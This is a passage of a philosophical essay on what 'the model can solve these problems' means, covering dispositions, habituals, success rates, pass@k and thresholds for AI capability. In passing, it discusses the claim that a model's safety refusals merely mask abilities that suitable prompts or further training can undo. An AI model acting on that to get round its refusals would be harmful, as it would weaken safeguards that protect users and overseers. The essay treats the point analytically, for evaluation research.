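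Whether a model accepted a generic depended most on whether it judged the statement factually accurate, though the models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had judged accurate. In six smaller models, Abassy and colleagues also changed the internal activity associated with each factor while the model was processing the question. Replacing a sentence's accuracy-related activity with that of a sentence the model had judged more accurate raised its rating by up to 1.8 points. The same replacement for strikingness changed the rating by at most 0.07 points.

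These results are evidence that models can learn the combination of prevalence, distinctiveness and characteristic properties from text without a separate rule for danger. That weakens one argument for Leslie's clause about striking properties, although people could still use such a rule. Abassy and colleagues warn that agreement with human judgments doesn't show that the models reach them the way people do. Prevalence and cue validity explained 55% of the variance in people's ratings of the feature sentences, but only 3% to 42% of the variance in the models' ratings, depending on the model.

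Other researchers have looked for an implicit quantifier in generics. Gustavo Cilleruelo and colleagues estimated it from the probabilities that language models assign to text, and Abassy and colleagues repeated the test by putting "all", "most" or "some" in front of each sentence. "All" fitted the most common properties best, and "some" fitted the rarest best. Cilleruelo and colleagues argued in 2026 that no single quantifier preserves the meaning of a generic, which fits the duck and book examples.

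Language models are less reliable as substitutes for human readers. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that laypeople and scientists, taken together, regard scientific conclusions stated as generics as more widely applicable than those stated in the past tense. Language models rated the generics as more widely applicable, and more credible, than people did.

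### From members to occasions

For a habitual, we count occasions in one subject's life, but it isn't always obvious what counts as one occasion. Menéndez-Benito's MIT course notes, *Habituals and Dispositionals* (2007), give an example from the linguistics literature. John has gone for twenty runs in his life and wore his old tennis shoes on one of them, so "when John runs, he wears his old tennis shoes" is false. But every run is part of a larger situation, his whole life so far, in which he wears the shoes. If that situation counted for every run, the sentence would be true, so we have to pair each run with its own wearing of the shoes.

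Once we have the occasions, the theories carry over fairly directly. Cohen's absolute reading requires John to wear the shoes on more than half his runs. A normality theory requires him to wear them on every normal run, so a run while the shoes are being repaired doesn't count. This is close to Fara's rule about permissible exceptions. Leslie's idea about striking properties also extends naturally to habituals. Most people would say that a dog bites postmen if it has bitten two in three hundred visits.

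Other habituals have no when-clause, so there is no total to take a percentage of. "Mary climbs mountains" can be true if she climbs a few a year, but three runs in a year would hardly make "John runs" true. A majority theory doesn't help explain this difference, since Mary doesn't climb on most days. Tessler and Goodman replace the percentage with a rate, the number of times somebody does something in a given period. They asked 40 people how many men and women had ever done each of 31 things, and how often those men and women did them. Other people then read, for example, how often John had run in the last two months, and judged the sentence "John runs". Tessler and Goodman report that these judgments closely agreed with their model, which compares John's rate with the rates from the first group's answers.

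They also think the relevant number is how often we expect something to be true, not just how often it has been true so far. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true even if none has come, because we expect her to deal with the next letter. If all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happened to have even social security numbers, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false, because we would give the next justice only about a one-half chance of having one.

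Some habituals can be true without any instance because they describe what something is able to do. Menéndez-Benito discusses "this car goes 200 kph", which can mean either that the car regularly goes that fast or that it is able to. On the second reading, it can be true of a car that nobody has driven yet. GEN gives the wrong result here if it covers every drive compatible with the car's design and condition, since the driver keeps to the speed limit on many of those drives. Some linguists also paraphrase "this program parses complicated sentences" with "can". But a habitual and the corresponding "can" sentence don't always mean the same thing. A doctor may say that a boy who has never touched a trombone can definitely play it, meaning that his lungs are strong enough, but the doctor couldn't say that he plays the trombone.

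### Success rates and "can"

For a habitual like "she sinks short putts when she tries", the total is the number of attempts, so a success rate can take the place of prevalence. Tessler and Goodman did not test sentences with "can", so applying their formula to success rates is an extrapolation, but it does fit some of the earlier cases. Karl draws a red card half the time, but so does everybody else, so p/m is 1. For Stephen Curry's 42.6% from three-point range, the formula gives 0.97 if the alternatives are people in general and they average 10%, and 0.60 if they are other professionals and the average is 36%. A golfer who sank 42.6% of very short putts, when others sink 90%, would get 0.13. The same success rate can therefore support "can" or fail to, depending on the task and the choice of alternatives.

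The kind of task may matter in other ways. Multiplying is characteristic of pocket calculators, and we would consider one defective if it got a tenth of its products wrong, but a weather forecaster who was wrong a tenth of the time would be outstanding. Danger might lower the requirement, so that "thieves can open this lock" is true even if only one thief in fifty can open it. Experiments on generics suggest that this effect is smaller than Leslie's examples imply, but the participants had nothing to lose by rejecting a true warning, whereas people assessing dangerous capabilities of AI models do.

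Suppose an AI model solves 40% of a set of problems. Two people who agree on this success rate may still disagree about whether the model can solve the problems. One may say it can because earlier models solved none, while the other may deny it because specialists solve nearly all of them.

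## Is a model's random failure the kind of exception a habitual allows?

A success rate of 40% doesn't show why the other 60% of runs failed. Under Fara's rule the reasons matter, because a habitual is true only if every exception is permissible. A failed run may be permissible if a tool crashed, as the gymnast's fall is when the deck moves. It is less clear what could make a failure permissible when everything worked but the answer was wrong.

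### Three kinds of failed run

A run can fail because of interference, an unsuitable prompt, or chance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes a similar division. It warns against inferring a lack of capability from a single failed item, because the grading software may have misread the answer, the wording may have been ambiguous, or the generation may have gone wrong by accident.

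Interference stops a good answer from appearing or being marked correct. A token limit may cut off a proof before its last line, or grading software may accept "0.5" but reject "1/2". These cases resemble masks. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) discuss a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The model and the filter together seem unable to produce harmful text, but they hold that the model keeps its general ability and that the filter masks it.

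Refusals are harder to classify because they come from the model's own training. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it attempts a harmful task, not how well it does when it tries. Their reason is that suitable prompts or a little further training can undo the refusals. On this view, a refusal also masks an ability. They admit that the case would change if no prompt could get past the refusals. We would then want to say that the training had removed the ability, although "if the model tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Betty's coma raises the same problem for the conditional analysis of human abilities.

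An unsuitable prompt can hide an ability, as bad lighting can. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a dim room. For a language model, they separate the query, such as a pair of numbers to add, from the text used to present it, and they count the choice of text as a background condition. But if an ability appears under only one exact wording, we may doubt that the model had it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) therefore defines a capability as performance that stays well above a baseline, on average over questions and prompts, and holds up under small changes of wording. Under this definition, we can excuse a model's failure on a garbled prompt but not on an ordinary rewording.

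In a chance miss, nothing interferes, the prompt is fine, and the model still produces a wrong answer. Perhaps it had a 10% chance of starting its proof with a false lemma, and this time it did. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek distinguishes two fragile glasses that may both break nine times in ten. One survives only if the blow lands on a small strong spot, while the other has a 90% chance of breaking wherever the blow lands.

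Two models that each solve a problem 90% of the time can differ in the same way. Suppose we give them the problem in ten different wordings. One model succeeds every time with nine of the wordings and never with the tenth, while the other succeeds 90% of the time with each. We can identify the wording that causes the first model's failures. The second model's failed runs took place under exactly the same conditions as its successful ones, so no description of the conditions will separate them.

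### How many failures are due to chance?

Repeating a test under fixed conditions helps to tell the causes apart. A lasting obstacle, such as a faulty grader, should make every run fail, whereas chance failures occur in only some runs. Three tests have results for five runs per task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operated a desktop computer at a low reasoning-effort setting. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 on coding scenarios, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 benchmark tasks.

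| Test | Model | Tasks | Solved in all five runs | Solved in some | Solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | Sonnet | 87 | 12 | 12 | 63 |

Astra failed 32 of its 250 runs, and 30 of those failures came from the six tasks that it never solved. If it had an 87% chance of success on every task, we would expect it to succeed in all five runs on about 25 tasks and to fail all five on practically none. Chance therefore explains very few of its failures. Astra failed the six tasks consistently, because of either a gap in its ability or a fault in the task or its checker.

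By contrast, half of GLM-5.1's results changed from run to run. *AgentLens* used this model because it could complete many scenarios but was inconsistent enough to show variation, so it isn't a typical case. Sonnet solved 28% of its tasks at least once and 14% every time. In a second set of five runs on 50 of those tasks, with the same configuration, scores varied on 46% of the tasks, compared with 25% in the first set, so even the amount of variation can be hard to estimate.

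Five runs are too few to show that a model solves a task reliably. A model with a 90% chance of success solves all five about 59% of the time, so models would probably fail some tasks in the "all five" column occasionally in a longer test. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ten systems attempted 28 tasks five times each. In 49 of the 280 combinations of system and task, the five attempts included both passes and failures.

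Total scores hide most of this variation, because chance misses on one task tend to cancel lucky successes on another. GLM-5.1's overall score in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a scale of 100. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, overall scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, but the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Almost 90% of the results for the Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026) varied by less than a point between runs. GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. A steady total is weak evidence that a model will solve any particular problem again.

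Some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting that switches off the random draw. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, notes that accuracy can move by a few points between runs with nominally fixed settings. This happens most with models that reason at length, because an early difference has more text in which to grow. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the small shifts in token probabilities from running the same model on different hardware or in different batches. These shifts are negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

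Setting the temperature to zero doesn't settle whether a model can solve a problem that it solves on 60% of ordinary runs. On most such problems, the model will then nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, depending on where the most probable token leads at each step. This removes lucky successes as well as chance failures.

### Chance as an excuse

On one view, a model's random failure is an exception that a habitual allows, like a free throw that a good basketball player misses even though nobody distracted her and nothing was wrong with the ball.

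Work on dispositions offers some support for treating random failure as such an exception. In *Dispositions and the Counterfactual Fallacy*, Chappell (2006) describes salt that sits in water and, by coincidence, does not dissolve. The salt is soluble the whole time, and nothing has masked or removed its solubility. Hájek describes a glass that survives a blow by luck but is still fragile, and he adds that its survival is lucky because it is fragile.

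Abilities seem to work similarly. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023) describes a tennis player who hits a serve slightly too hard because of a random error in mental processes she has little control over. Storrs-Fox agrees with Austin that a person can be able to do something on a particular occasion and still fail, and proposes that such abilities can be more or less fallible. Heering, in *Failure and Success in Agency*, and Carter, in *Exercising Abilities*, reject the thesis that a person exercises an ability only when she succeeds. If they are right, a basketball player may exercise her ability to make free throws even on a throw that misses.

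If every chance failure counted as an allowed exception, models would be credited with too many abilities. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has one chance in 10^50 of producing any particular ten-token answer. Because that chance isn't zero, for any question whose answer UNIFORM could write out, there is a possible run on which it answers correctly. But a single success, even an actual one, doesn't give UNIFORM an ability. Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few ability claims are true of it.

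That conclusion goes against the natural idea that doing something shows one is able to do it. Mandelkern points out that ability also seems to require control, and that these two ideas conflict when someone succeeds by fluke. Harding and Sharadin reply that there is a weaker sense of "can" in which any success shows that the success was possible. They think this sense may matter when someone decides where to deploy a model, but they reject it as an account of what evaluators want to know.

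A failure isn't a permissible exception merely because it happened by chance. UNIFORM's failures are all chance misses, since nothing interferes with it and no prompt would help. If chance were enough, the habitual "UNIFORM proves theorems when someone runs it" would have only permissible exceptions. Fara could reply that nothing in UNIFORM's make-up explains this habitual, as with the boat's owner who had never learned to do a handstand. But that reply doesn't work for a weak model that finds a genuine proof on one run in fifty. Its parameters help to explain the proof, and the other 49 runs are chance misses, yet it is plainly false that this model proves the theorem when someone runs it.

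A defender could say that chance misses, like John's drives to school, are allowed only when there are few of them. This gives the right result, but it makes chance a very different excuse from the others. A lack of oxygen excuses each failure to burn separately, whereas a chance miss is excusable only because the model usually succeeds. If we heat a piece of wood a thousand times in a vacuum and it never burns, we have no evidence against its being disposed to burn, but a thousand straight misses by a model with a good prompt and working tools are strong evidence that it can't solve the problem.

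One could instead treat an unlucky draw as interference, but if that excuses the model's wrong answers, it gives us the same reason to withhold credit for its right ones. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that assigns scores to tokens, and count the procedure that picks tokens as a background condition. On that definition, the draw takes place outside the model, like the content filter. But the filter only removes outputs that the model would otherwise produce, while the draw produces both the successes and the failures.

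### A disposition to succeed with probability p

We could also describe the model without excusing its failures. According to the website Generative Science, the philosopher J. L. Mackie used the term "sure-fire" for dispositions that always manifest while they are present, such as the solubility of salt. Other dispositions, which philosophers often call propensities, manifest only with some probability, as when a radioactive nucleus decays. We could say that a model has a propensity to solve a given problem, with success rate p under stated background conditions.

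If a model has a propensity of 0.9 to answer correctly, a wrong answer isn't an exception to that propensity, just as a coin landing tails isn't an exception to its having an even chance of heads. The model has the same propensity on every run, whether it succeeds or fails. Evidence against the claim has to come from many runs together. Ten failures in ten runs would be strong evidence against a success rate of 0.9, because at that rate they would have a probability of one in ten billion.

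For a language model, p has a fairly clear meaning. If x is the prompt, the probability of an answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from x and the tokens before it. The success rate is the sum over all the answers that count as correct:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x), for every correct y

There are far too many possible long answers to compute this sum, so evaluators estimate p from repeated runs. But the formula still helps with a worry of Hájek's. If we explain a disposition by saying that a thing would probably respond in a certain way, "probably" may refer to a propensity, which many philosophers regard as a disposition that comes in degrees. We would then be explaining dispositions by dispositions. A language model's probabilities come from a calculation that we can describe without mentioning abilities or dispositions.

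The formula also depends on the prompt. Hájek describes a glass with one strong spot. It almost certainly survives a blow to that spot and almost certainly breaks if struck elsewhere, so there is no single chance that it would break if struck. Similarly, a model has no single success rate on a problem until we fix the wording or the mixture of wordings.

Interference still produces exceptions on this account. Suppose a model solves a problem on 90% of runs when its calculator works and never when the calculator is down. During an outage its chance of success is zero, but it keeps its propensity to succeed 90% of the time with a working calculator. Fara's treatment of masks fits the outage well, but not the 10% of runs that fail while the calculator works, because the 90% figure already accounts for those failures.

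This seems to me the better account of chance misses. It also explains why the free-throw shooter's occasional miss needs no excuse, since nobody claimed that she never missed. But it doesn't yet explain "can", because every system has some success rate on every problem, including UNIFORM with its one chance in 10^50. The idea of a disposition doesn't supply a minimum rate either. Hájek suggests that rattlesnakes may be disposed to attack when provoked, in contrast with more docile snakes, even if they attack less than half the time. A system's propensity determines what to expect from its next run, but we need something more to conclude that it has an ability.

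### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin offer a definition meant to supply what is missing. They start from a view they attribute to most people who work on machine learning, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. They object that a model can be reliably right by coincidence. If Kevin has memorised which vases in the test are forgeries, we can't infer anything from his perfect score about his ability to detect new ones. Similarly, if a model answers "57" to "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", we wouldn't conclude that it can add.

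To exclude such cases, they add a condition modelled on trying:

A model M is able to do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across the queries for A, M reliably succeeds in doing A when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing A.

"Directed at" does the work that "tries" does in the old conditional analysis. Harding and Sharadin sometimes speak of a model "trying", but they don't claim that it has intentions. They test for it by changing the input. An output counts as directed at addition if it meets two conditions:

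- It changes when the evaluator makes a relevant change to the input, such as replacing 23 with 24.
- It stays the same when the evaluator makes an irrelevant change, such as replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

The model told to output 57 will normally fail the first condition, since it still answers 57 after we replace 23 with 24. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 will normally fail the second, and so will UNIFORM. Harding and Sharadin present this as one possible test. It can't distinguish abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and it doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant.

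Their procedure for evaluators follows from the definition. The evaluator prepares many queries, runs them under several sets of background conditions, and uses a test fixed in advance to discard the outputs that weren't directed at the task. If the remaining outputs are reliably successful under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability.

The definition depends on "reliably", but Harding and Sharadin don't specify how reliable a model must be. They say only that this depends on the ability, since for something like hate speech we may worry if the model produces it in even one situation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise uses a minimum success probability to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses", but requires only that it be above 0 and at most 1.

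The phrase "some set of background conditions" also needs care when answers vary by chance. Harding and Sharadin include the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws, among the background conditions. If a model has an even chance of solving each of ten problems, it will solve all ten under about one seed in 1,024. An evaluator who could pick the seed afterwards could therefore find conditions in which the model made no mistakes, but the model would still have only an even chance on an eleventh problem. Reliability has to mean success across seeds as well as queries, so the seed should vary from run to run while the other conditions stay fixed.

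Austin said that he could have holed the putt he missed, in conditions exactly as they were. Nobody can replay a putt, but an operator can replay a model's failed run. The run will fail again if the seed is the same and there are no rounding differences, but it may succeed with a new seed. Whether the model could have solved the problem in exactly those conditions therefore depends on whether we count the seed as one of them.

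### Discarding failed runs

Any rule that lets evaluators discard failures raises Martin's question again about which other things have to be equal. An evaluator who believes that a model can solve a problem may take each wrong answer as proof that the model wasn't trying. By that standard, any model succeeds whenever it tries, however bad it is. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by requiring evaluators to decide on the test in advance.

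Fixing the test isn't enough if the test favours right answers, as Harding and Sharadin's can when outputs are random. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" correctly on 60% of runs, and its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. The evaluator rewords the question, runs it once more, and keeps the original output only if the answer stays the same. An original answer of 57 passes this check 60% of the time. An original answer of 58 almost never does, because the second run will usually produce 57 or some other wrong number. The evaluator therefore keeps about 36% of the outputs, nearly all of them correct, and reports that the model adds almost perfectly when it tries. A model that was right on 10% of runs would look just as good, although the evaluator would keep only about 1% of its outputs. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a result when a model tries on very few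 queries, but an evaluator may not consider 36% very few.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by running each version of the question many times and comparing how often each answer appears. Replacing 23 with 24 should make 58 the most frequent answer, and rewording the question should leave the frequencies roughly as they were. If both happen, that is evidence that the model is adding. Evaluators don't have to judge any single run, so they can keep the chance misses in the count.

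Storrs-Fox identifies a further difficulty for accounts that count only the cases in which someone tries. He imagines Emma, who always manages to take a sweet if she tries, but sometimes gets distracted before she can try. Her ability seems perfect if we look only at her attempts, but the distraction makes it less than perfect. Similarly, a model might lose track of a long question on 30% of its runs and answer a different one, while getting 95% of the rest right. Its success rate is 95% if we discard the runs on which it lost track, but a user would get a correct answer only about two times in three.

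His own proposal excludes only cases where a person intentionally doesn't do the thing, such as a golfer who misses on purpose to spare her opponent's feelings. A refusal resembles this deliberate miss, and losing track of the question resembles Emma's distraction. Evaluators can use the distinction without crediting the model with intentions, since they can usually see from the text whether an output declines the task. They can also see from the log whether a tool crashed or an answer reached the token limit. Evaluators can check for all of these without knowing whether the answer was right, and they should then discard every run in which one of these occurred, including any that succeeded.

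## What would make "the model can solve these problems" true?

Once evaluators have set aside the runs that a refusal or a crashed tool spoiled, they still have a mixture of right and wrong answers. Whether that mixture makes "the model can solve these problems" true depends on how one reads the sentence. It could mean any of the following:

- Existential reading: for each problem, some run succeeds, or could succeed.
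- Threshold reading: the success rate is at or above some level.
- Habitual reading: the model solves the problems when someone runs it, and every failure is a permissible exception.
- Generic reading: in general, the model is able to solve such a problem on an occasion.
- Bare rate: the speaker gives up "can" and states how often the model succeeds.

### Three models and ten problems

Suppose testers give three models the same ten problems and run each model ten times on every problem, with good prompts and working tools.

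- Model A solves six of the problems on every run and the other four on none.
- Model B solves every problem on six runs out of ten.
- Model C solves each problem about once in a hundred runs.

For simplicity, we treat these figures as the true success rates. On each problem, p is either 1 or 0 for A, 0.6 for B, and 0.01 for C.

A and B both average 60%, but retrying after a failure can help only with B. Suppose a user brings an eleventh problem of the same sort. Either model has a 60% chance of solving it on the first run. If that run fails, B still has a 60% chance on the second run, but A has no chance, because the failure shows that A never solves this problem.

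The sentence generalises over both problems ("these problems") and runs ("can"). A gets the same result every time it attempts a given problem, so its failures are exceptions among the problems. B solves every problem on at least one run, which makes its failures exceptions among the runs.

### At least one success

If the runs on a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Two formulas follow:

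- chance of at least one success in k runs: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- chance of k successes in a row: p^k

For B, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 0.99, and the chance of success in all five is 0.6^5, or about 0.08. For C, the chance of at least one success is 0.05 in five runs, 0.72 in 128 runs and over 0.99 in 500.

In machine learning, Pass@k is the share of a set of problems that a model solves at least once in k runs. To predict it, one has to apply the formula to each problem and then average the results, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* does. For A, this gives 0.6 for any k. Applying the formula to A's average of 0.6 would wrongly give 0.99 for five runs.

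The same paper uses this point to explain a puzzling training result. Some models trained on automatically checked rewards did better than before when they had only a few runs, and worse when they had many. The paper suggests that training pushed the success rate on some problems towards 1 and lowered it on others, making a model like B more like A. If B turned into A, the average on a single run would stay at 60%, but the share of problems solved within five runs would fall from 99% to 60%.

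On the existential reading, the sentence is false of A and true of B. For C, the answer depends on whether a run must actually succeed or only be able to. C has a 90% chance of failing all ten runs on a given problem, so it will probably fail every run on about nine of the test's ten problems. If it is enough that a run could succeed, the sentence is true of C, but it would also be true of a model that picks tokens at random.

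A defender of the existential reading can limit the number of runs and require a good chance of success within that limit, but this makes it a threshold reading. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a model needs a success rate of at least 0.31 per run if it gets eight runs, and about 0.023 if it gets 128.

### Thresholds in philosophy

The idea that a certain proportion of successes is enough comes from work on dispositions. Making the stimulus more precise does not repair the simple conditional analysis. If "fragile" means "would break if it fell one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness", a block like Kroll's, with its one weak spot, might count as fragile, and a delicate glass might not, because it happens to survive that fall. The analysis also doesn't explain how one glass can be more fragile than another, since a conditional is simply true or false. Manley and Wasserman (2008),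 in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, list these among five problems for conditional analyses, besides finks and masks.

Manley and Wasserman themselves propose considering all the specific ways C could come about, such as a drop from a certain height at a certain angle. They call each of these a C-case, and count x as disposed to M if, and only if, it would M in a "suitable proportion" of them. The block breaks in very few of these cases and the glass in many, so only the glass is fragile. The proportion need not be a majority. They imagine Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about one evening in three.

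The word "would" causes trouble when outcomes depend on chance. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however one drops it. It is surely fragile, but one can argue that "it would break if dropped like this" is never strictly true of it. Models A and B show how large the effect can be. If each problem is a C-case, A would solve six of the ten, a proportion of 0.6. B's proportion is zero, because on any problem a run of B might fail, so we can't say that B would solve it.

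Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter points out that context then has to set two levels, one for the share of cases and another for the probability within each case. Vetter prefers to count every possible drop, together with its outcome, as a separate case, so that we need only one level. For models, this means pooling all the runs on all the problems, which gives both A and B 0.6. Vetter thinks that anyone who wants two levels must show that they explain something a single level doesn't. For models they do, because they determine whether it is worth running the model again after a failure. We could keep a single level by asking about one problem at a time, but we would need the other level to say anything about all ten.

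Vetter also asks what a suitable proportion is suitable for. A fragile thing might break 70% of the time when somebody drops it. But if fragility is the disposition to break in any situation, then times when the thing stands safely in a cupboard also count, and the figure could be below 1%. If any proportion can be suitable, the formula rules out very little until somebody explains how context determines which one is. Vetter's partial answer, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, is that a disposition should at least make its manifestation more likely than not, other things being equal. On every problem, B would pass this test and C would fail it.

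Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, applies the idea of a proportion to abilities and calls the result the success view:

S has the ability to A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to A.

A darts player can hit the bull's-eye if she hits it in enough of the relevant situations in which she intends to. Context determines which situations are relevant and how many successes are enough. Jaster calls the proportion of successes across these possible situations the "modal success rate" and distinguishes it from the agent's track record, which is only evidence for it. For a model, starting a run can take the place of the intention. The ten runs on each problem are then its track record, and p is the modal success rate. We need the distinction because C will usually fail all ten runs on a problem that it solves, on average,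 once in a hundred runs.

Whether a model that refuses a task has the ability to do it depends on which situations we count as relevant. Jaster discusses Betty, who is in a coma. If she remains in the coma in all the relevant situations, she never intends to raise her arm, so there is no sufficient proportion of successes. Similarly, if we consider only situations in which a model refuses a task, it lacks the ability to do it. If we also count situations in which somebody has removed the refusals by further training, it may have the ability. On Jaster's view, people who seem to disagree about this can both be right, because they are considering different situations.

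Jaster also allows for how well somebody performs. If R measures reliability and A measures the quality of the performances, a simple model of the overall degree of ability is (m × R) + (n × A), where m and n are weights that depend on the context. For most problems that people give to models, an answer is either right or wrong, so n is zero, but n wouldn't be zero for an essay or a long proof with a small gap.

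### Cut-offs in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have recently proposed definitions of the same form, with numbers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* divides problems into three groups according to a model's success rate:

- A problem is feasible if p is at least 0.125. At that rate, a model that makes eight runs will on average find one correct solution.
- A problem is in the null set if p is below about 0.023. This comes from a statistical rule of thumb, according to which a model that has failed all of 128 runs very probably has a success rate below 3/128.
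- Problems between the two levels are transitional.

By these standards, all ten problems are feasible for B, six are feasible for A, and none is feasible for C. The levels guarantee less than they may appear to. At p = 0.125, the average number of successes in eight runs is one, but the chance of no success is 0.875^8, or about 34%. C has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 runs on any one of its problems, even though they are all in the null set, where the paper treats success as effectively impossible.

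A threshold also gives odd results when a problem has several steps. Suppose a model has an independent 0.3 chance of getting each step right. Every step is feasible, but the chance of getting five in a row right is 0.3^5, or about 0.002, so the five-step problem is in the null set. If training raises the rate on each step to 0.7, the chance rises to 0.17 and the five-step problem becomes feasible, although the model could already do every step. The researchers tested this by training models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and then giving them chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

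Other definitions apply the cut-off to the average success rate, as Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in the Master Key Hypothesis. If their baseline is well below 0.6, A and B both have the capability, even though A never solves four of the problems.

Their experiments also show that a success rate means little without its background conditions. The model Qwen1.5-7B solved 8.0% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark without a prompt to reason step by step. It solved 20.1%, with no further training, when the researchers changed its internal activity as it ran, using a pattern taken from a larger model. With a threshold of 10%, the model can solve these problems only if the permitted conditions include that kind of intervention.

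### What excuses and generalisations add

On the habitual reading, whether the sentence is true depends on why the model failed. Nothing interfered with the runs in the example, so A's failures on four problems have no excuse, and the sentence is false of A. B and C fail only by chance. If chance misses are permissible exceptions, the sentence is true of both models, even though one of them fails 99% of the time; otherwise it is false of both. One could allow chance misses only when they are few, but that sets a minimum success rate, and misses in 40% of runs are hardly few.

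The habitual reading does better when failures have an identifiable cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a model whose score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, fell by almost half after additional training. The model often wrote the right answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training set-up had given it no practice in when to stop. Correcting the mistake raised the score from 25 to 66 without any change to the training data. If A failed its four problems for a reason like this, the failures would be permissible exceptions on the habitual reading, but they would still lower A's success rate.

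For rare achievements, however, the habitual reading is too strict. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. "Bolt runs 100 metres in 9.58 seconds when he tries" is false, and it would be strange to call all his slower races permissible exceptions. They also cite Kenny's suggestion that pushing one's wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope may be so hard that doing it once establishes the ability. This seems to conflict with Kenny's example of the hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once but lacks the ability to do so. The difference may be that nobody crosses Niagara on a tightrope by luck, so a single crossing is strong evidence of skill.

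The generic reading requires that, in general, the model is able to solve such a problem on a given occasion. This is plausible for B if a model can fail on a run where it was able to solve the problem, as Austin thought a golfer could miss a putt he was able to hole. It is implausible for C, just as it is implausible that a beginner can make a hole in one. A is harder to classify because it is able to solve most of the problems, but a majority isn't always enough to make a generic true. Most Canadians are right-handed, for example, but "Canadians are right-handed" still sounds false.

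The problems that A fails may have something in common. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* sorts test questions by the information a model needs, the type of task, the operations required and the form of the answer. It treats a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over a group of similar questions. If A's four failures were all on counting problems and its six successes all on algebra, people would stop talking about "these problems" and say that A can do the algebra but not the counting. B's problems can't be divided this way, because B has the same success rate on every one.

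Reporting only a success rate avoids having to decide what rate counts as "can". But "it solves 60% of these problems" could describe either A or B, so a useful statement needs at least two numbers, such as the share of problems the model ever solves and its success rate on those. These are 60% and 100% for A, and 100% and 60% for B. Someone who reports both numbers still hasn't said whether the model can solve the problems, and the listener has to decide whether it is good enough.

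The table applies each reading to the ten problems, with 0.5 as the level for the thresholds.

| Reading | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential: each problem has some chance of success | false | true | true |
| Threshold on each problem | false | true | false |
| Threshold on the average | true | true | false |
| Habitual, if chance is no excuse | false | false | false |
| Habitual, if chance is an excuse | false | true | true |
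| Generic | doubtful | plausible | false |
| Bare rate | 60% | 60% | 1% |

If the level were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the sentence would be false of all three models at every threshold. We could then say that A can solve most of the problems, but not that B can solve any of them.

### When is another run worth having?

B's 99% chance of at least one success in five runs helps a user only if the user can tell which answer is right. That is often possible. A programmer can test whether a program works, and software can check a formal proof. But someone who asks for a medical diagnosis or a forecast and gets five different answers may have no way to choose among them.

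A user who can't check the answers can take the most common one. For B, the probability that at least three of the five runs are right is 0.68, so a majority vote is only a little better than a single run. If B's wrong answers are all different, the right one also wins when it appears only twice, which raises the probability to about 0.91. Voting doesn't help with C, because the right answer turns up once in a hundred runs and any mistake that C makes twice will outvote it.

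Even a good check may not be enough for C. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. In 10,000 runs of C, it would accept about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half the answers it accepts would be wrong. In 10,000 runs of B, it would accept about 6,000 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The lower a model's success rate, the more a user has to rely on the checker, and the less natural it is to credit the model alone with solving the problem.

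One could reply that five runs and a check make up one well-organised attempt. Fara took a similar view of trying. According to Vetter, he held that a person can try to fall asleep by closing his eyes and doing long division, because trying may consist of putting oneself in circumstances that help. Vetter objects that someone who can't swim can also put himself in such circumstances, by taking lessons. We wouldn't therefore say that he can swim. There has to be a limit for models too, because an operator allowed to do anything that helps could train the model on the ten problems first.

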